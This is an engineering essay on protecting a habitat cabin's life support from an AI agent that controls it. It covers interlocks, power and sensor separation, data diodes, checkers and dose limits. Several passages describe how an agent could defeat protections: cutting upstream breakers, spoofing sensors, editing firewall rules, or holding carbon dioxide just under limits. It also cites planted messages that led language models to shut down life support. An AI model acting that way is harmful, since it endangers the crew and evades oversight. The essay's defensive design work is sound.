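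Bayt says designers should first prevent human error, then make it less likely and easier to correct, and finally limit the damage. The cabin's emergency oxygen valve shows why limiting the damage matters. The Shuttle had a valve beside the pilot's left leg that let about nine kilograms of oxygen an hour flow straight into its cabin. The same flow into the 90-cubic-metre cabin would raise the oxygen to the fire-risk level of 21 kPa in about 18 minutes. With a narrow fixed opening like the one in the hardwired oxygen line, someone who opened the valve in a panic could safely leave it open overnight.

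## Separating power, sensors and wiring

The cabin's backup scrubber, the wall switch for its fan and the alarms in the sleeping compartments all run on batteries. If the agent controls the charger, it can let the batteries go flat, and all three protections will fail together. Any part that an interlock shares with the controller makes the interlock less independent. The shared part is often something nobody thinks of as safety equipment, such as a connector, a fuel pump or the fan that cools a cabinet.

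### One wire to three computers

In 2007 the Russian side of the International Space Station had two sets of three computers, so that if one in a set failed, the others would keep working. On 13 June all six lost power. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007) reconstructed the failure from NASA's internal reports. The atmosphere control system stopped working, and the autopilot could no longer fire the thrusters needed to steady the station while a visiting Shuttle undocked. The crew had about eight weeks of oxygen, so they were in no immediate danger. But the commander, Fyodor Yurchikhin, said after landing that they would have had to stop the mission if they hadn't restored the computers, according to Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008).

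A new section of truss did not cause the failure, though engineers first suspected it because the crew had attached it about a minute earlier, and adding a large piece of metal can change the station's electrical state. The crew got some computers running by using jumper cables to bypass a device that monitored the incoming power. Four of the six had restarted by 16 June, according to *International Space Station* (2007), a status report from ESA, which had supplied the computers.

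The cause became clear only when the crew took the equipment apart over the following weeks. Connector pins on the power monitor were wet and corroded, and one of its wires had short-circuited. That wire carried a "power off" command to all three processing units. The monitor was meant to protect the computers from surges by turning them off, but corrosion in one place triggered the same command when there was no surge.

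The water probably came from a faulty dehumidifier nearby. It kept switching on and off, which released bursts of vapour, and its stream of cold air sometimes chilled the cables below the dew point. Life support equipment had therefore disabled the computers that ran life support. An AI agent in charge of humidity could also accidentally disable an interlock by letting water condense on its connectors.

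Two months later, one of the station's three American command computers shut down unexpectedly, and a backup took over at once (Harwood, 2007, *Engineers troubleshoot station computer problem*). The cause evidently could not reach the other two. On the Russian side, three separate monitors, each able to switch off only its own computer, would have prevented one short from stopping all three computers, provided the monitors were not all in the same damp place.

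### Tracing shared parts on the drawings

A designer can look for shared parts by tracing drawings with two coloured pencils. In one colour, the designer starts at a device that has to act, such as the backup scrubber's fan, and traces everything it needs back to its source. The designer then does the same in the other colour for the equipment that the agent controls. Anything marked in both colours is shared. The designer has to trace several drawings because no single one shows every kind of sharing.

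| What may be shared | Drawing to trace it on | Example of a problem in the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One-line diagram, which shows each circuit as a single line | The main and backup fans meet at one breaker |
| Sensor | Instrument loop diagram | One carbon dioxide signal branches to both the agent and the interlock |
| Cable route | Cable list and routing plan | Wires for both fans pass through one connector |
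| Cooling | Airflow and coolant diagrams | The agent controls the fan that cools the interlock's battery |
| Network | Network diagram | Alarms reach sleeping crew over the same network the agent uses |
| Location | Floor plan | Both scrubbers sit under a pipe that could leak |

Engineers normally ask what happens if each shared part fails. When an agent runs the system, they also need to ask whether the agent can command that part.

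NASA's design standard for crewed spacecraft requires redundant systems, including their power supplies, controls, wiring and fluid lines, to be separated or protected from each other so that one unexpected event is unlikely to stop both. It bars their wires from sharing a bundle or connector. The standard also reports that on the space station, dust and fibres passed through a screen with half-millimetre holes, clumped together behind it and cut the flow in ventilation systems by up to 80 per cent. Two cabin fans on separate batteries could therefore still clog at about the same time if they draw in the same lint.

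Drawings show what the designer intended, which may differ from what the installer did, so somebody has to follow the actual cables by hand. On the space station, the crew found the fault by sight and touch after scopes and probes had failed to find it.

### Nuclear divisions and spacecraft batteries

US nuclear plants separate their emergency equipment more thoroughly than almost any other facility. Each plant has at least two sets of this equipment, called divisions, and one is typically enough to cool the reactor. Each division has its own switchgear, batteries for instruments and valves, and diesel generator, which starts in about ten seconds. Ordinary equipment can connect to this "safety-grade" supply only through a device that stops the equipment's faults from reaching it, such as a breaker that opens automatically in an accident.

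Cable routes were the weak point at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. In 1975, a worker there used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the foam sealing a gap around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including some from divisions that were supposed to be separate, and one reactor lost its emergency core cooling. Operators kept the fuel covered by improvising with other pumps. US fire rules for older plants now call for measures such as a three-hour fire barrier between redundant cables, or about six metres of clear space with fire detectors and automatic suppression. Few cabins of 90 cubic metres have that much room, so the designer would have to run the cables along opposite walls or through fire-resistant conduit. A flood can also disable separate divisions together, as it did at Fukushima, which lost both AC and battery power.

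The Apollo command module had three batteries for re-entry, which together held about 3.4 kilowatt-hours. Fuel cells in the service module supplied power for the rest of the flight, using oxygen from the same tanks that supplied the crew. When one of Apollo 13's two oxygen tanks burst, the one beside it soon leaked empty, and the crew lost their main supplies of both electricity and oxygen. They saved the batteries for re-entry and topped one up from the lunar lander. NASA later added a third oxygen tank on the far side of the service module and a backup battery that held more than three times as much energy as the re-entry batteries combined.

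The two approaches differ because the nuclear plant's fuel needs cooling for years, whereas Apollo's crew needed power only until they got home. A habitat in Earth orbit with a capsule attached can use Apollo's approach. A Mars base needs an approach closer to the nuclear plant's, with a second power source that can run indefinitely, because its crew has nowhere to evacuate to.

### How hospitals divide emergency power

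Hospitals separate their emergency power according to what it feeds. NIH's *Electrical Design of Healthcare Facilities* (2026) describes three branches for American hospitals where a power failure could kill a patient:

- The life safety branch feeds exit lights, alarms and emergency communications.
- The critical branch feeds patient care areas, such as emergency treatment rooms and coronary care. Equipment for life support belongs here too, according to Electrical Contractor's *Power to the Branches*.
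- The equipment branch feeds large machinery, such as medical suction, compressed air and smoke control.

A transfer switch moves each branch from the utility's supply to the generators, which have to start within ten seconds. Heating, lifts and operating room ventilation may come on later or be switched on by hand, so that the generators don't take the whole load at once. An electrical code from 2008, reproduced in Solar365's *517-Health Care Facilities*, requires the wiring of the life safety and critical branches to be entirely independent of all other wiring.

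Ventilators can lose power for ten seconds during the changeover even when everything works, a hospital official says in East Idaho News' *Superstorm Sandy Tests Hospital Preparedness*. Ten seconds alone would do little harm, because a paralysed patient has about a minute's oxygen, but a ventilator that shuts down may take longer than that to restart, and someone may have to re-enter its settings. Intensive care ventilators therefore usually contain a battery that takes over at once and lasts at least half an hour. Few functions in the cabin need to switch over this quickly, since the crew have hours after the scrubbers stop. The fans for closed sleeping compartments can stop for a few minutes, and only the alarms must run without a break.

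Small hospitals may put all three branches on one transfer switch if they draw no more than 150 kilovolt-amperes. A habitat designer shouldn't use this exemption, even though the cabin's equipment draws only about 2 kilowatts and would easily qualify. The exemption makes sense only if nobody is likely to misuse the switch, and an agent in control of it could cut off everything with a single command.

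### New York, October 2012

After Hurricane Irene in 2011, NYU Langone Medical Center in Manhattan spent several million dollars protecting its backup power from floods. It relied on rooftop generators and built a flood-resistant house for the pumps that sent them fuel. But Richard Cohen, the hospital's head of facilities, explained in ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement* that some of the circuits that distributed the generators' power were still in the basement.

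Floodwater from Hurricane Sandy reached those circuits on 29 October 2012. Water also burst into the underground vault that held the fuel tank, and sensors there shut off the fuel pumps. Staff took about an hour to get to the pump house and reset them, and in that time the hospital's leaders decided to evacuate. When the pumps restarted, power returned to intensive care and other areas with a distribution panel on a higher floor.

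Accounts from the time differ on what happened to the generators. Associated Press' *Power out at NYC hospital; 200 patients evacuate* (2012) reported that a generator had failed. The student newspaper Washington Square News (2012) wrote that the sensors had shut down the rooftop generators, and quoted an official who called it "a fuel problem." According to EC&M's *Hurricane Sandy*, the hospital said the generators for its acute care building had not failed and had kept several floors supplied. Both statements defending the generators came from the hospital's side, which was under public criticism at the time.

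Staff moved more than 200 patients, including 20 babies from neonatal intensive care. Some ventilators ran on their own batteries. Four of the babies' ventilators had no batteries, so nurses pumped air by hand while carrying those babies down the stairs, according to an eyewitness report relayed by KFF Health News.

Nearby Bellevue Hospital had also protected its fuel pumps after Irene, with airtight doors. Its generators were on the 13th floor and its pumps in the basement, which filled with up to 18 feet of water. When the mains failed, the generators started before staff had counted to ten, Ofri writes in *Bellevue and the Hurricane*. At about ten that night, staff learned that the pumps were under water and the generators' own tank would be empty by midnight.

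The Hospitalist's *Don’t be caught unprepared* reports that if the generators stopped, intensive care would have had six working outlets for 56 patients. A committee of people who weren't treating those patients began deciding who would get the outlets. Staff turned off non-essential electricity and placed people with oxygen tanks beside every ventilated patient. FEMA's *New York’s Bellevue Hospital takes mitigation steps after Hurricane Sandy* recounts that staff and volunteers carried fuel up the stairs in five-gallon containers for the next 13 hours, so the plan was never needed. The hospital evacuated after its water pressure began to fall. The flood had also knocked out the internet-based phones, which made it hard for staff to coordinate.

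In both hospitals, tracing the generators' fuel and output on a floor plan would have led to the basement. At NYU, as on the space station, a protective device then shut off something essential. The vault's sensors had correctly detected water, but the pumps stayed off until someone could reach the reset. In a cabin, any protective device that can stop a must-work function needs a reset that people can reach in the conditions that trigger the device.

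### What the agent can switch off

The cabin's carbon dioxide relay starts the fan if the relay loses power, so an agent can't defeat it by cutting that power. But if the agent opens a breaker further upstream, the relay connects the fan to a dead wire. The designer has to list every breaker between the power source and the fan and find out which ones accept commands. The interlock's supply should branch off before the first breaker that does, with its own fuse.

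An agent may have an innocent reason to open such a breaker. When power runs short, somebody has to choose which equipment to turn off, a process called load shedding. A circuit labelled "CO2 AUX 2" that has drawn almost nothing for a year looks harmless to turn off. The 2008 hospital code specifies in advance which extra loads drop off automatically if a generator is overloaded. In a habitat, the agent can still choose which loads to shed, provided the interlock's circuit isn't one of the options.

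The agent could also cause a power shortage by turning on every heater at once, which would make the voltage sag and the fan slow down. A simple relay that senses low voltage can disconnect all the equipment the agent controls. The relay's contacts must not be able to disconnect the interlock's power supply, or the cabin will have the same fault as the Russian computers.

Sharing a sensor is a subtler mistake. Suppose the agent and the interlock both rely on one carbon dioxide sensor, and it sticks at a low reading. The agent slows the scrubber because the air appears to be good, and the interlock gets the same reading and does nothing. A single fault has caused the danger and disabled the protection. At 2 hidden failures per million hours, that would happen about once in 57 years. If the agent had its own sensor, both sensors would have to fail, which would happen about once in 6,500 years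 if the failures were independent. Dust or a bad calibration could affect both, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

Voting among sensors doesn't remove the problem. If the agent relies on one of three sensors and that one sticks, a two-out-of-three interlock works only if both of the other sensors work. In this case, US nuclear rules require the remaining sensors to cope with a further failure, which is one reason many plants have four.

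The agent can safely read the interlock's sensor as long as it can't recalibrate the sensor, switch it off or use it for control. The agent might still fool the sensor by blowing clean air over it, so the sensor belongs near where people breathe, well away from any air outlet.

### One-way data links

A data diode lets the agent see the interlock's readings but not send anything back. Usually, a light source on the interlock's side shines down an optical fibre to a detector on the agent's side. The agent's side has no light source and the interlock's side has no detector, so no command can travel the other way. Nuclear plants use such links to send data out of their most sensitive networks. An optocoupler, a chip containing a tiny lamp and a light detector, would do the same job for a single signal. The cabin's interlock has so few signals that it could use one for each.

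In *Integrating Ethical, Legal, and Technological Safeguards in Space-Focused Cyberbiosecurity*, Dove, Chamberland and colleagues instead recommend firewalls to isolate a space habitat's life support from its payloads and the crew's internet. Their position paper has no test results. A firewall would help keep planted messages away from the agent, and it is more flexible because it can let some traffic through in both directions. But an agent with enough access could edit the firewall's rules, because they are stored in software.

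The sender on a one-way link gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to repeat each reading and number the readings so the receiver can detect gaps. The link also doesn't prevent the agent from misreporting the readings, so the crew's gauge should connect on the interlock's side of the link. The link gives no protection if a technician plugs the same laptop into both sides.

A data diode can't isolate the fan from the agent, because the agent has to send commands to the fan to do its job. The diode can only protect the interlock that overrules those commands.

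The designer also has little reason to send the interlock's fault status to the agent. In the risk calculation, an agent that knows when the interlock has failed is about twice as likely to get past it. A fault lamp that only the crew can see would be enough.

### Power the agent cannot spend

An agent could manage a habitat's power very well, running heaters while the solar panels are in sunlight, sparing the main batteries and planning around the crew's day. Giving the interlocks their own panels, batteries and radiators would add a lot of mass, and much of that capacity would sit idle. A lighter arrangement shares the solar panels but gives the most basic functions their own battery and wiring.

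The table estimates what those functions would draw in the 90-cubic-metre cabin. The figures are rough assumptions and would need measuring on real equipment.

| Load | Power |
|---|---|
| Fan for the lithium hydroxide backup scrubber | 20 watts |
| Fans for the ducts and sleeping compartments | 12 watts |
| Coolant pump | 20 watts |
| Sensors, relays, alarms and a few lights | 8 watts |
| Total | 60 watts |

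A 60-watt load uses about 4.3 kilowatt-hours over three days, a little more than Apollo's re-entry batteries held. At 120 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh 36 kilograms, and three days of lithium hydroxide would add at least 13.5 kilograms. If the main scrubber drew 500 watts, mostly to heat its beds, running it for three days would take a 300-kilogram battery. The separate supply should therefore feed only the backup scrubber.

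The coolant pump is easy to forget. If it stopped, the cabin would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour even with the other equipment off, mainly from the occupants' body heat, and would go from 22 to 40 °C in about 12 hours.

The reserve reduces efficiency only slightly, because 60 watts is 3 per cent of what the cabin's equipment uses. The designer can subtract those 60 watts before giving the agent a power budget. The battery should charge from the main supply through a diode, which lets current in but not back out, and a charger with a fixed voltage limit. An agent could then stop the battery from charging but couldn't drain it. A low-charge alarm on the interlock's side would warn the crew while the battery was still nearly full.

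If the supplies are completely separate, a working one can't help a broken one. The space station's crew restored its computers with jumper cables, and Apollo 13's crew charged a command module battery from the lander. A permanent connection would let faults and commands pass between the two supplies, so it is better to keep a cable on a hook until the crew need it. If the habitat has a robot arm, the hook should be out of its reach.

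## Setting the limits within which the AI may act

A hardwired interlock with its own battery can keep four people alive in the cabin, but it does not guard against a wide range of conditions. Carbon dioxide is normally about 0.27 kPa, and the interlock does nothing until it reaches 0.8 kPa. No interlock covers cold, noise or poor sleep. An AI agent is useful only if it controls some of these conditions, so the designer has to decide how far it may change them.

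### Four layers

A common arrangement puts two simpler controllers between the AI and the interlock. The AI proposes settings, and a checker, a short program the AI cannot edit, passes on only those within fixed limits. A simple, fixed fallback controller takes over when the AI fails or a person disconnects it. The interlock works regardless of what the AI and the two controllers do.

| Layer | What it does | Example for carbon dioxide in the cabin |
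|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Proposes settings | Asks for a target of 0.35 kPa overnight to save power |
| Checker | Passes or refuses each proposal | Refuses any target above 0.4 kPa, NASA's everyday limit |
| Fallback controller | Runs the equipment at fixed settings | Takes over at 0.5 kPa and aims for 0.27 kPa |
| Physical interlock | Connects the scrubber directly to power | Trips at 0.8 kPa |

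If the fallback controller fails as well, the gas takes nearly three hours to climb from 0.5 to 0.8 kPa.

When a plan contains an excessive setting, it is safer for the checker to refuse the whole plan and keep the last settings that passed than to trim that setting to the nearest permitted value. Trimming can turn a sensible plan into a bad one. If the agent asks for more ventilation and more heat together, and the checker trims only the heat, the cabin gets cold.

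The checker also has to watch the cabin, because a command that is safe now may be unsafe in an hour. Before it lets the scrubbers stop, for example, it can require that

p + r·t < 0.4 kPa

where *p* is the current carbon dioxide level, *r* is the fastest it could rise and *t* is the time until the next check. Four people working hard raise the level by about 0.2 kPa an hour. If the checker looked only when the agent submitted a plan, every four hours as in Habdank's habitat, the level could rise by more than 0.8 kPa in between, so the checker could never let the scrubbers stop. If it looks every minute, it can allow a stop and restart them in time.

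Each refusal should light a lamp and go into a record the agent can't alter, because an agent that keeps requesting 0.6 kPa may be acting on a bad sensor reading or a planted message.

### Backup, constraints and voting

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI used inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-run equipment. According to the report, mature safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three design patterns from a late draft of the report, and the published version has sections on all three.

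| Pattern | How it works | Does it need software? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI backup | A simpler function takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions | No, if one reading can trigger the switch and the backup is a fixed action |
| Supervision with constraints | The AI may choose only from a safe set of actions | No for a fixed limit, such as a stop on a valve; yes if the limit depends on the situation or on past readings |
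| Redundant models with voting | Several AI models produce an output, and a voter combines them | Yes for the models, though relays can count yes-or-no votes |

The backup may be a "null action", in which the equipment does nothing. This suits the cabin's vent valve but not its scrubber fan.

Egawa and Mariani present voting as the pattern for cases where designers have neither a backup nor known limits. This might apply to an AI that recognises pedestrians, since nobody can write down every safe answer. Life support is different, because people have known for decades how much oxygen and carbon dioxide a person can tolerate. The draft also recommends making the models diverse by using separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Language models from different companies may still fail together. In Habdank's study, the same planted messages led both a Grok model and a GPT model to shut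 down life support, so a vote between those two might well have approved the shutdown.

TR 5469 offers information but sets no requirements. A fuller successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to BSI, the British standards body. It was still unfinished in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of the part containing examples.

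### What the fallback controller needs

A fallback controller can be as plain as a few thermostats and PID loops, but its designer has to get the changeover right.

The controller that takes over from the agent needs its own stored set points. If it starts from the agent's last settings, it will continue any mistake the agent was making. People also carry settings over. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients with use of fully automated ventilation* notes that when staff switch a ventilator from automatic to manual, they tend to copy the settings the automation had reached. The researchers therefore recorded manual ventilation first. A crew taking over from an agent should have the normal settings printed beside the controls.

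The fallback also has to start smoothly. If a PID loop has been running in the background without controlling anything, its running total of past errors can become very large. The loop would then open a valve fully the moment it took over. Engineers prevent this by freezing or resetting the total until the loop takes control.

Designers often trigger the changeover when a "heartbeat" stops. This is a signal that a controller sends every few seconds to show that it is running. Monitoring it detects a crash but not a bad decision, because a hijacked agent can go on sending the signal. The fallback should therefore also take over when a cabin reading passes a threshold, when the checker has refused several plans in a row, or when a person turns a switch. Only a person should be able to hand control back, as with the wall switch for the fan.

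### Data centres and occupied buildings

The best-known early case of AI controlling cooling equipment is in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind and Google began in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations. By 2018 the AI was acting directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. The local control system verified those actions before carrying them out, Cooling Post reports. Energy savings rose from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent over nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*.

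Two independent programs therefore applied the limits, and operators could switch the AI off and return to the site's ordinary rules. Google also kept the AI to a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for reliability. Later projects kept the same structure. In tests on the chillers of two large commercial facilities, a hard-coded safety module restricted neural networks to actions it classified as safe. Another team used AI to run a data centre's air-cooling units for 2,000 hours, saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy and recorded no breach of the limits.

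AI now adjusts heating and cooling in occupied offices and shops. BrainBox AI, a Canadian company that the air-conditioning maker Trane bought in 2025, sells software that sends new settings to a building's existing control system. Many such systems use BACnet, a common language for building equipment. In BACnet, each output, such as a damper, has 16 priority slots, and the equipment uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is filled. Slot 1 is for manual life safety commands and slot 8 is for a human operator, so an installer can give the AI a lower-priority one. If the AI clears its slot, the equipment falls back to the ordinary schedule in a slot below it.

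If the AI crashes without clearing the slot, however, its last command can stay there indefinitely. The slots are also only software, and on many networks a program that can write to slot 16 can also write to slot 1. A habitat that used BACnet would need a timer to clear the AI's slot and something outside the network to stop the AI from writing to the others.

These projects provide little evidence about how an AI would run a sealed cabin, because servers can tolerate a warm afternoon and office workers can open a window or go home.

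### Ventilators and oxygen

Closed-loop ventilators come much closer, because they adjust breathing support for people who may die without it. On one of these, INTELLiVENT-ASV, the clinician chooses a preset for the patient's condition, and the preset fixes target ranges for oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. The software keeps adjusting the size and rate of breaths and the oxygen supply to stay within those ranges. The clinician can override the preset at any time, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*. The software also reduces support to test whether the patient can breathe alone, and restores the earlier level if breathing falters.

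The presets differ because no single range suits every patient. The usual target for exhaled carbon dioxide is 35 to 45 mmHg, but it is 45 to 55 for patients whose carbon dioxide is always high and close to 35 for those with a brain injury. For both groups, the clinician also keeps manual control of the pressure that holds the lungs open between breaths.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this system in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The researchers randomly assigned 1,514 adults to automated ventilation or to ventilation by staff following a strict protocol, and analysed the 1,201 for whom they obtained consent. Over 28 days, the median patient spent 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with automation and 16.3 without it, a difference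 that chance could easily explain. Death rates were similar, at 37.2 per cent with automation and 36.5 per cent without it. The automated group spent more time at settings that the researchers considered good, but The Bottom Line points out that the trial had enough data to judge this in only 13 per cent of patients.

In a more favourable analysis of 62 trials, described in NEJM Clinician, automated weaning shortened ventilation by an average of 1.7 days. The strict protocol may explain some of the gap, since automation has less to improve when the staff are already doing well. It is still unknown whether automation saves staff work. Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues, some of whom ran the trial, regret in *Beyond equipoise* (2026) that neither it nor another large trial of automated ventilation measured workload.

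A simpler device adjusts oxygen for patients breathing on their own. In a trial of 300 adults at four American hospitals, patients on the device were in the target range for blood oxygen 85 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when staff adjusted the flow, Critical Care Reviews reports. The trial didn't show that patients recovered faster or died less often. Kelley (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, adds that American regulators had not cleared the device for sale.

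Each patient wore two oxygen sensors, only one of which guided the device. The device improved time in range by 28 percentage points as measured by the sensor that guided it, but by 14 as measured by the other. A controller can look better than it is on the reading it controls, so the cabin's checker should use different sensors from the agent's. In one case, a poor signal during sleep made the device raise the flow to 15 litres a minute, the most it could deliver, and the patient had a nosebleed. The flow had stayed within the device's limits. The researchers then required humidified oxygen at flows above 8 litres a minute.

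FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives makers of such devices advice that would suit a habitat. It asks them to describe every fallback mode (the state a device enters when a fault stops it) and to make sure that switching between modes doesn't harm the patient. They should study how separate control loops affect each other, as when one drug controls blood pressure and another controls the depth of anaesthesia. The guidance warns that users may become complacent and lose skills. It is not binding and makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, although it asks makers to describe how they trained any model they use.

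The ventilator trial supports letting a machine act within narrow limits that a person has chosen. The software in the trial followed fixed rules, and trained staff were close by, so the trial isn't evidence for letting a language model do the same.

### Keeping language models off the controls

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance was written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

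CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved, though it does not rule out AI control altogether. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. It also observes that simple predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while language models typically work in the business offices, possibly on data exported from the plant. An agent that sets the cabin's oxygen would work much closer to the equipment than those language models do. Almost any change to the air in a sealed cabin could become a safety decision, unlike most temperature choices in an office building.

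Under the section on failsafe mechanisms, owners should make sure an AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. They should also add the new ways it can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it to existing safety and emergency procedures. Elsewhere, the guidance calls for a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger the change. The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves out how quickly the fallback must act and whether it should be separate from the AI's computer, which are the two things a habitat designer most needs to specify.

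*ARIA*, a proposed design for Mars habitats, goes further and keeps the language model away from the equipment. Conventional software detects faults, specialised reasoning agents analyse them, and a language model gives the crew a ranked list of options. Nothing the model writes can operate hardware until a person confirms it. The proposal works through an imaginary emergency in which a carbon dioxide scrubber weakens while the algae that help to clean the air are dying, with Earth 19 minutes away by radio. In this scenario, the model finds a remedy that a tired crew would probably miss, and carbon dioxide peaks at 6.4 mmHg, below the proposal's 7.6 mmHg threshold for impaired thinking.

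The result is only an illustration, since its inventors also chose the emergency and what the crew would miss. A peak of 6.4 mmHg is about 0.85 kPa, which would have tripped the 90-cubic-metre cabin's interlock. The confirmation step suits rare and serious actions, such as venting air or shutting down a scrubber, but would work less well for routine ones, because a person who approves forty small changes a day soon stops reading them. The crew would also be choosing from a list that the model wrote, which may not include the right answer if the model's assessment of the situation is wrong.

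### Harm within the limits

Limits normally exist to contain brief departures from good conditions, and nobody expects people to live at them. But an agent told to save power has a reason to keep conditions there. It could hold the cabin at the lowest permitted temperature and the carbon dioxide just under its limit for months, without breaking a rule or intending harm.

With only the interlock in place, the agent could hold carbon dioxide at 0.79 kPa. NASA's exposure limit for stays of a week to six months is about 0.7 kPa, so the crew could be exposed to more than the limit for weeks without tripping the interlock. On the space station, the odds that an astronaut would report a headache roughly doubled with each extra mmHg (0.13 kPa) of carbon dioxide.

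The checker's limit of 0.4 kPa solves this problem in the main cabin, but not necessarily in the sleeping compartments. Suppose the crew complain about noise and the agent slows the duct fans at night. The level in a compartment settles at

p = p₀ + nRT / Q

where *p₀* is the level in the air coming in, *n* is the amount that the sleeper exhales per hour and *Q* is the airflow. A sleeper exhales about 0.66 moles an hour. With 15 cubic metres of air an hour from a cabin at 0.27 kPa, the compartment stays below 0.4 kPa. With 3 cubic metres, it reaches about 0.8 kPa, and the cabin's sensor still reads 0.27. The sleeper wakes with a headache, and the agent has done what the crew asked.

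Leaving the fans at full speed may be no better, because the noise could keep the crew from sleeping enough. People who sleep only six hours a night for two weeks do about as badly on tests of attention as people who have missed a whole night or more, and they often don't realise it. A crew in that state would be slower to notice a problem and to use an override.

### Limits on dose, rate and combination

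A dose limit restricts how much exposure builds up over time. The simplest version is a running average:

average = (1/T) ∫ p dt, taken over the last *T* hours

If someone sleeps for eight hours at 0.79 kPa and spends the other sixteen at 0.27 kPa, their average for the day is 0.44 kPa, which exceeds a daily limit of 0.4 kPa. Limiting the level in every compartment to 0.4 kPa would also catch this, but that limit would be exceeded whenever somebody exercised with the door shut. The checker has to calculate each person's dose from sensors near where they sleep and work.

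Because the daily limit applies to an average, the agent could still keep a sleeper at 0.79 kPa for six hours every night. A second limit over a shorter period, such as an eight-hour average of 0.5 kPa, would prevent that. FDA similarly asks for both the maximum rate and the total amount over time when a device delivers a drug.

A dose limit also protects only against the harm it was designed for. The usual American recommendation for protecting hearing allows eight hours a day at 85 decibels and doubles the time for every 3 decibels less. At 60 decibels, the allowance is about 2,600 hours, so a full day of fan noise uses less than 1 per cent of the daily dose. Noise at that level doesn't endanger anyone's hearing, but few people would sleep well in it, and the World Health Organization recommends about 30 decibels in bedrooms.

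Rate limits stop sudden changes, such as a fall in pressure that hurts people's ears or a heater that switches on and off every minute, but they miss slow ones. An agent that cools the cabin from 22 to 18 °C over two weeks changes it by about 0.01 °C an hour, which no sensible rate limit would block. The checker can catch this drift by comparing today's settings with a set the crew approved, rather than with yesterday's.

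Readings that are each acceptable on their own can be harmful in combination. Suppose the checker allows oxygen between 17 and 21 kPa and total pressure between 50 and 59 kPa. At the normal pressure of 55 kPa, 21 kPa of oxygen is 38 per cent of the air. At 50 kPa it is 42 per cent, and materials burn more readily as the percentage rises. A separate limit of 38 per cent on oxygen's share would rule out this combination.

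| Kind of limit | Example for the cabin | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Carbon dioxide below 0.8 kPa | Poisoning within hours | Weeks at 0.79 kPa |
| Dose | Each person's daily average below 0.4 kPa | Long, mild exposure | Harms with no agreed dose, such as broken sleep |
| Rate | Temperature changes of at most 1 °C an hour | Sudden swings | Slow drift |
| Combination | Oxygen below 38 per cent of the air | Acceptable readings that are dangerous together | Combinations nobody thought of |

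Simple hardware can enforce the level limits but not much else in the table. An electrical circuit can average a reading by charging a capacitor slowly, but over a week the charge leaks away faster than the reading changes it. A mechanical hour meter that runs only while carbon dioxide is above 0.4 kPa does a little better. It shows the crew how many hours they have spent above that level, but it counts 0.41 and 0.79 kPa alike. A circuit with two sensors and a few resistors could compare oxygen with total pressure, but each combination of quantities needs its own circuit, and ten quantities make 45 pairs.

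Most of these limits therefore have to be in software, either in the checker or in a separate safety controller with a fixed program. That is more acceptable here than it would be for the scrubber fan, because slow harm leaves time for a person to step in. If the checker has a bug that lets the cabin get too cold, the crew have weeks to find it. They need a record of past readings that the agent can't change, which a small logger on the interlock's side of the one-way link could keep. They should also trust their own senses, and CISA suggests training staff to use theirs to check an AI's output. A weekly paper form about headaches, cold and sleep might reveal a problem that no sensor in the cabin measures.

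### Room to act in an emergency

Tight limits can do harm in an emergency that nobody planned for. If the cabin has a hole of one square centimetre, the total pressure falls from 55 to 40 kPa in about 24 minutes. An agent might sensibly add oxygen to keep the crew alert while they look for the hole. But 17 kPa of oxygen at a total pressure of 40 kPa is more than 42 per cent, so the checker would block this because of the fire risk, which could contribute to the crew passing out.

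Presets like the ventilator's would be better than loosening the everyday limit, which would give the agent extra freedom on thousands of ordinary days to prepare for one emergency. A rotary switch on the wall could offer "normal", "leak" and "fire" settings, each with its own limits, and only a person could turn it. The "leak" setting might allow 50 per cent oxygen for two hours and then return to "normal" unless somebody renewed it. The physical interlocks would stay in force throughout.

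An unconscious crew can't turn a switch, so the cabin could change presets automatically when the pressure falls. But the agent must not be able to create the trigger, just as it must not be able to create the smoke signal that cuts off the oxygen. Low pressure might meet this requirement because the vent valve needs a person's key, but only if the agent can't lower the pressure some other way, such as by cutting off the nitrogen during a slow leak.

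Limits can also be looser in the direction that does little harm. The agent may need permission to slow the scrubber fan, but it can be free to speed it up, open the dampers between compartments or wake the crew. That lets it respond to many unexpected problems without being able to cause a worse one.

Much of an agent's value in an unfamiliar emergency comes from diagnosing the fault, which requires no control of the equipment. It can read every sensor, compare the pattern with the manuals and tell the crew which panel to look behind. Tight limits do the most harm when the remedy requires more quick, simultaneous adjustments than a person could make by hand. The designer can look for such cases in the record of refused plans. If several refusals turn out to have been mistakes, an engineer can widen the limit that caused them after testing the change, but the agent should have no say in it.

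## Proving that the protection works and keeping it working

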